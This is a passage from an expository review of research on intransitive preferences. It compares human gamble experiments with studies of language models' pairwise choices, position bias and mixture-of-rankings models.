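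Even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not rule out several rankings, since a student's ranking could have changed between sessions. In Tversky's published figures, the sum in the triangle inequality reaches 2.35 for two students, each for some set of three gambles. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of such a sum is about 0.15, so 2.35 is more than two standard errors above the limit of 2. But these are the largest of 80 sums, ten for each student, and some would be high by chance. The figures are therefore only weak evidence of a preference that is itself cyclic.

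### Reanalysing earlier experiments

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether data from many earlier experiments could have come from a distribution over rankings. They examined 107 sets of choices that pooled different people's answers, including those of May's students. Twelve sets lay outside the linear ordering polytope, four of them significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone could produce about five significant results in 107 tests, so these results gave little evidence against a distribution over rankings. They reached a similar conclusion about the human and animal data they examined as a whole, which included Tversky's.

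This result weakens the evidence from earlier experiments for cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that the participants had none, because cycles in opposite directions can cancel out when data are pooled, as in Birnbaum's example of the three groups. Wasson and colleagues found a related problem in language models, where averaging created a consistent order that the separate sets of choices lacked.

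The tests also assume that every choice is an independent draw from the same distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for some of the pooled experiments, which let people revise earlier answers. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) disputes the assumption more generally, and Birnbaum and others have since reported that people's repeated choices violate it.

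Counting cycles is not a good alternative, because the count doesn't show how many preferences would have to change to make someone consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks the numbers 0 to 101 from largest to smallest, except for one reversed pair. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one cycle of three, through 2, 1 and 0. If she prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, reversing that one preference would make her consistent.

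Many experiments force people to choose even when they are indifferent. Their choices are then close to coin tosses, which often produce majority cycles by chance in small samples.

### Butler and Pogrebna's triples

Butler and Pogrebna looked for cyclic choices among gambles inspired by the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three gambles, one of them a control. Each gamble had three equally likely payoffs. The students chose between the gambles in pairs, ranked each set of three, did an unrelated task, and then repeated the choices and rankings. Each student was paid according to one randomly drawn question.

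The students' choices formed cycles 26.5% of the time outside the control and 6% of the time in it. Mistakes do not seem to explain the cycles. In 366 cases a student gave the same three answers both times, and in 117 of those the answers formed a cycle. The 51 students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6.

The fourth set had the most cycles. X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. Most students' choices favoured Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. The published totals show majority cycles in this direction in three sets. (Butler and Pogrebna list a different group of five sets as violating weak stochastic transitivity, but they state the condition in a stricter form than the usual one.)

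| Set | Y over X | Z over Y | X over Z | Triangle sum | Students who repeated the cycle | Birnbaum's estimate of those who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 2.09 | 26 of 100 | 51% |
| 7 | 57.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 1.86 | 12 of 100 | 34% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 76.5% | 53.5% | 1.98 | 17 of 100 | 38% |

The pairwise figures alone could come from several rankings, because sets 7 and 10 satisfy the triangle inequality and set 4 exceeds the limit by less than two standard errors. The linked answers are much more informative. In set 4, about 60% of students gave cyclic answers each time, whereas fresh-draw choosers would do so at most a third of the time and single-draw choosers never would. The cycle was repeated by 26 students in set 4 and 17 in set 10, well above the nine or so that fresh draws could produce.

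Students' rankings of all three gambles in set 4 also suggest that they weren't drawing from several rankings, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Students chose Y over Z in 35.5% of their pairwise choices, so if they were drawing from several rankings, they should have put Y first at most 35.5% of the time. They put it first 48.5% of the time. Butler and Pogrebna take such results as evidence of cyclic preferences. But they also found that seeing a third gamble changed how students compared the other two. Of the 129 choices of Z over Y in set 4, only 32 matched the student's ranking of the three. This effect alone could make students with several rankings fail the test.

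Birnbaum fitted his model to the repeated choices and found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in sets 4, 7 and 10. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the share of students with these preferences were 40%, 19% and 24%. His estimate for this cycle averaged 18% across all 11 sets. The model fitted sets 7 and 10 well but not set 4, where 33 students moved away from the cycle the second time and only 13 moved towards it. Ranking the gambles between the two rounds of choices may have changed some students' preferences.

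These are the strongest of the human results because they allow for mistakes and differences between people. They do not support the idea that people choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. In set 4, that rule favours X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but most students showed the opposite cycle. Nobody repeated the cycle the rule predicts. Birnbaum considers regret a better explanation, because someone who fears missing a large prize gives extra weight to Z's £27 when comparing it with a guaranteed £10.

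## What language models' choices show

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and if each question starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier answers. With some models, researchers can also see the probability of each possible answer instead of estimating it from a sample.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

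Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times. They took random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. This probability fell sharply as the models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

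Mazeika and colleagues also modeled each outcome's utility as an independent, normally distributed random variable. These utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately for larger language models. As explained in the previous section, such utilities cannot produce a majority cycle, so a good fit, like a low cycle rate, is evidence against majority cycles.

A model that rarely gives cyclic answers may still have several rankings. An agent that draws a new ranking for each answer can often give cyclic answers even without a majority cycle, so a cycle rate below 1% suggests that the largest models answer most questions almost the same way every time. The choice of outcomes also helps keep the rate low, because rankings can produce a cycle only where they disagree, and almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid impact.

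The order of the options also affects the results. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever was labelled "A". It always chose $10,000 over the car, and always chose the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret choosing "A" in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick something. They found that utilities fitted much better when they averaged the two orders, which counts "always A" as a 50% preference for each option.

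*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies a similar measure of cycles to 20 models. For questions from Quora, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models chose the option in one particular position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally good. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For GDPval, a set of work tasks, the correlation was only −0.25. Part of the trend towards consistency may therefore come from more capable models being less influenced by position.

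### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gambles like those Tversky had given to students. They used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the prizes and chances, both presentation orders and ten random seeds, and collected 60,000 choices. Pooling the two orders gave them 20 choices from each model for each pair in each format.

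They then measured how strongly the choices supported weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, each compared with an unrestricted model that allows any pairwise probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 results gave substantial evidence for the unrestricted model. Ten of these counted against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from a single format, in which the chances were written as percentages and the prize had a dollar sign before it.

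The mixture of rankings was the best explanation in most cases, but this is weaker evidence for several rankings than it seems, because the method gives higher scores to hypotheses that rule out more possibilities. With five options, a mixture of rankings allows about 5% of all combinations of pairwise probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity allows about 12%. Choices that fit perfectly can therefore favour the mixture by a factor of up to 20, but weak stochastic transitivity by only about 8.

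Suppose a model ignores the gambles and always picks whichever is listed first. When researchers pool the two presentation orders, the model chooses each gamble in every pair 50% of the time. These probabilities lie well inside the linear ordering polytope, so the mixture would score close to 20, even though the model has no ranking of the gambles. Weak stochastic transitivity would score only about 1, because tiny deviations from 50% would decide every majority. The choices of the base models, which had no chat training, supported the mixture most consistently, but a simple preference for one position would have produced the same result.

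### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the responses of others. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when these models compared long answers to the same question. A judge that chose at random would have a rate of 25%, or 33% if the count leaves out cases where one answer has already beaten both of the others.

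In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses from 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most when the three models it was comparing were of similar quality, but GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Chawla and colleagues note that these violations make a leaderboard depend on which model serves as the baseline.

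Xu and colleagues set the judges' temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. Such a judge acts like a majority chooser, so few of its violations of transitivity can come from random draws. The rest might come from several rankings, from the order in which the responses are shown, or from a rule like that of Tversky's employer, who compares different pairs on different qualities. Cycle rates alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

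### Several lists of scores in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested the several-rankings explanation directly. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger American city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the pedestrian a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people face the same dilemmas. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, presented each pair in both orders, and labeled the options with random letters.

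The researchers first tested whether a single score per item with independent noise could explain the choices, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity remained when the researchers examined each combination of prompt and order separately.

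The size of the violations varied greatly. In the Moral Machine task, OLMo 3 7B's violations exceeded the average expected from noise by about 0.09. For city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's exceeded it by only 0.0002, which was still statistically significant. That result is less reliable, because the test uses each item's average win rate in place of its score, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. If a model can tell large cities from small ones, its scores will be widely spread.

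Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five components, each with its own list of scores. For every comparison, the agent in their model draws component k with probability π_k. It then tosses a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise uses that component's scores, r_k, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A≻B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(r_k(B) − r_k(A)))]

Each component of the model corresponds to a distribution over rankings rather than a single ranking. Bradley–Terry scores correspond to such a distribution, as the Luce model showed, and a coin toss has the same effect as drawing from all possible rankings with equal probability. The complete model is therefore a special case of the mixture of rankings.

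A mixture of two components can produce a cycle, although a mixture of two rankings cannot. Suppose one component, with weight 0.3, always follows A≻B≻C. The other, with weight 0.7, has scores of 1.30 for C, 0.65 for B and 0 for A, so it chooses C over B 66% of the time, B over A 66% of the time and C over A 79% of the time. Together they choose A over B with probability 0.54, B over C with probability 0.54 and C over A with probability 0.55.

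### How many components the models needed

The researchers measured the effective number of components, which accounts for their weights. Two components with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
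| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.

In the Moral Machine task, a single component was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices. It favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Describing the human choices took three components. The largest (59% weight) resembled Gemma 4's. The second (26%) favored saving doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law over children and pregnant women. The third (15%) was unrelated to Gemma 4's choices. Gemma 3 12B's choices matched neither of the two largest human components, and one of its own components favored saving pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The two Gemma models'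 overall rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

Overall rankings can also hide similarities and conflicts between models' components. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings in this task, but some of their components agreed. Other pairs of models had similar overall rankings but components that conflicted.

Several components can reflect uncertainty rather than several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its largest one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, because the model seems unsure about particular cities rather than careless with all of them. The model resembles the novice who follows conflicting computer guides more than the person who wants both rest and company.

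To check that the extra components did not merely fit noise, the researchers removed all comparisons of some pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the missing results. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single list of scores did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and populations. Yet the earlier fits had more than one component for five of the seven language models on jokes and for four on populations. On those two tasks, the number of components is therefore weak evidence that a language model has several rankings.

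The prediction test also compares the mixture only with a single list of scores. An equally flexible model that allowed cycles within a component, such as the arrows described earlier, would be a stronger comparison. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several components and that they have no evidence beyond the choices themselves that the components exist. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. The two highest numbers in the table, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the maximum of five, where the estimates are least reliable.

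### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues asked whether models could rank violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A one-sentence scene illustrated each violation. In a physical care scene, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in a loyalty scene, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The scenes came in six blocks of seven, ordered from the most to the least serious.

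The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two scenes was morally worse, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They analysed each block and each presentation order separately, which gave 60 sets of 21 pairwise probabilities.

The majority preferences followed one ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. The model chose in line with that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight of those 36. The researchers also checked whether any weighted average of all 5,040 possible rankings gave the observed probabilities. Such a mixture fitted 13 sets, five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and three from Grok. It fitted no sets from Llama 4 or Gemini.

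All 13 sets that fitted a distribution over rankings also fitted a single ranking. According to this test, none of the 24 sets with intransitive majorities could have come from a distribution over rankings. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that several consistent rankings cause the cycles.

The cycles were nevertheless rare. Each set contains 35 groups of three principles, and the detailed results list cycles in only 39 of the 2,100 groups, or 1.9%. GPT-5.2 had cycles in two of its 420 groups and Llama 4 in 14. These rates are not far from the under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest models. The results of Wasson and colleagues look worse mainly because a single cycle makes a whole set fail.

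Presentation order had a large effect. Reversing it changed whether the majorities were transitive in 8 of 30 comparisons, and changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of them. In one block, Grok ranked the violation of physical care first under one presentation order and second to last under the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result under both orders in three of its six blocks.

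### Why an exact test rejects the mixture so often

Chawla and colleagues favour a special case of the hypothesis that Wasson and colleagues mostly reject. These findings can both be true because the two groups ask different questions. A mixture can predict choices better than a single list of scores and still fail to reproduce every probability.

An exact test is especially hard to pass when a model is nearly certain. Suppose it chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.999 each, and A over C with probability 0.95. The more likely choice in each pair fits the ranking A≻B≻C, but the triangle sum is 0.999 + 0.999 + 0.05 = 2.048. This is slightly above the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings fits exactly.

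This model would pass if the test allowed each probability to be wrong by 0.02. Wasson and colleagues allow for rounding errors in their calculation, but their paper has a blank placeholder where the size of the tolerance should be. In at least three of their sets, the model followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed the mixture test. Such a failure shows that the model's errors are uneven, but it doesn't show that the model has cyclic preferences.

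An exact test is also easier to fail with more options, because one violation is enough to reject an exact mixture and 50 items contain 19,600 groups of three. Chawla and colleagues' data would very probably fail an exact test too. Measuring how far each dataset is from the nearest mixture would make the two studies easier to compare.

### How presentation order can create or hide a cycle

Wasson and colleagues analysed each presentation order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues pooled both orders and all four prompts when they fitted the mixture.

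Suppose a model has one list of scores, with 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for C. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula but adds one point to whichever option comes first. In the original order, A comes before B and C, and B comes before C.

| Preference | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 17% | 38% |
| B over C | 60% | 17% | 38% |
| C over A | 55% | 90% | 73% |

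The original order produces a cycle, but the reversed order and the average both give C≻B≻A. If the scores and the bias were ten times as large, the percentages in the original order would be about 98%, 98% and 88%. Their sum is far above the limit of 200%, so no mixture of rankings could produce them, but the average of the two orders would satisfy the limit. A researcher would therefore reject the mixture after analysing only the original order but accept it after pooling both, although the model has only one list of scores and a bias.

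The same example shows a weakness in one of the controls that Chawla and colleagues used. Analysing each order separately leaves any position bias at full strength, so the remaining violations might have come from position. Their pooled data rule out a bias that is the same for every pair, since averaging the two orders would cancel it, but those data also combine four prompts. A test that kept one prompt and averaged the two orders would exclude both that bias and the mixing of prompts as explanations.

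Position may also explain some of the changes that Wasson and colleagues observed. The violation of physical care was never ranked last in the original order, but it was ranked last four times in the reversed order. This could happen if it was usually listed first in one order and second in the other, and the model favoured one position. However, in the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among the same three violations in both orders, so position is unlikely to have caused it. In these violations, a member of staff loudly interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general announces that he would never buy an American product.

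### What pooling does to the evidence

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its separate sets fitted a mixture. The four average rankings were similar, with physical care first and loyalty last, which suggests a shared moral order that the separate sets often lack.

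Averaging choice data can make a mixture of rankings appear to fit when it doesn't fit the separate sets of choices. The linear ordering polytope, the set of choice probabilities that such mixtures can produce, is convex. The average of any points inside it is therefore also inside, but points outside it on different sides can have an average inside too. A good fit to pooled data is therefore poor evidence that a model draws from several rankings. The components that Chawla and colleagues found may partly represent different prompts or presentation orders, and the researchers suggest adding presentation order to their model.

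Averaging can break weak stochastic transitivity. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows one ranking, but their average is 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which is a cycle. Similarly, none of Llama 4's separate sets had more than five violations, but their average had 11 among 35 groups, more than coin tosses would produce on average.

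Wasson and colleagues conclude that the pooled order is an artefact. They add that the pooled rankings match none of the separate ones, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth block. Wasson and colleagues also pooled different scenes under the same principle, so a model could reasonably rank loyalty differently in each block. Chawla and colleagues pooled only different ways of asking about the same items, which is less likely to hide a reasonable difference in ranking.

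Pooling probably explains much of the conflict, but it's unclear how much, because the studies have no models in common and the open-weight models are mostly smaller than the commercial ones. Song and colleagues also pooled both orders and found that a mixture usually fitted. Wasson and colleagues have published their 60 sets of probabilities, so other researchers could average the two orders within each block and check how many of the 30 resulting sets fit a mixture.

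Both studies found intransitivity that a mixture of several rankings does not seem to explain. In eight of the 28 model–task pairs that Chawla and colleagues examined, the fitted mixture settled on one component, which cannot violate strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 4's Moral Machine choices were one of these pairs, yet each prompt and order showed significant violations when analyzed separately. A position bias that disappears in the pooled data could explain both results, as could a small cyclic tendency that the mixture cannot represent.

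### Models that reason and models that act

Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning in all five models because they could not read answer probabilities after a model had written out its reasoning. They acknowledge that reasoning might change the results. It could lead a model to weigh the same considerations for every pair and so follow one ranking more closely. It could also make the model's answers vary more, if chance determines which consideration it writes about first.

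Chawla and colleagues tested some models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B. Neither was consistently close to a single ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest effective number of components in the Moral Machine task, and OLMo 3 had the highest for city populations. The researchers did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so these results do not show what effect reasoning had.

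A model's written reasoning could provide the missing independent evidence for the components. If the model draws a ranking for each answer, researchers should be able to group its answers by the value mentioned in the reasoning, such as protecting the young or respecting the law. The choices within each group should then follow one ranking more closely than the choices as a whole do. This test would be informative even though the written reasoning may not describe what determined the answer.

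Asking for linked answers helped to separate the explanations for the students' choices, but it does not work when every question to a model starts a new conversation. The answers are then independent, so a model that draws rankings can only act like a fresh-draw chooser. Researchers could still offer all three options at once, as described in the previous section.

When an agent carries out a long task, its earlier choices stay in its context. It might keep the first ranking it draws, as a single-draw chooser does, or draw a new one at each step. Song and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's preferences stay the same over a series of choices. Such a test could put all three comparisons into one task, vary their order, and repeat the task many times. Cycles within a task would be evidence that the agent is not a single-draw chooser.
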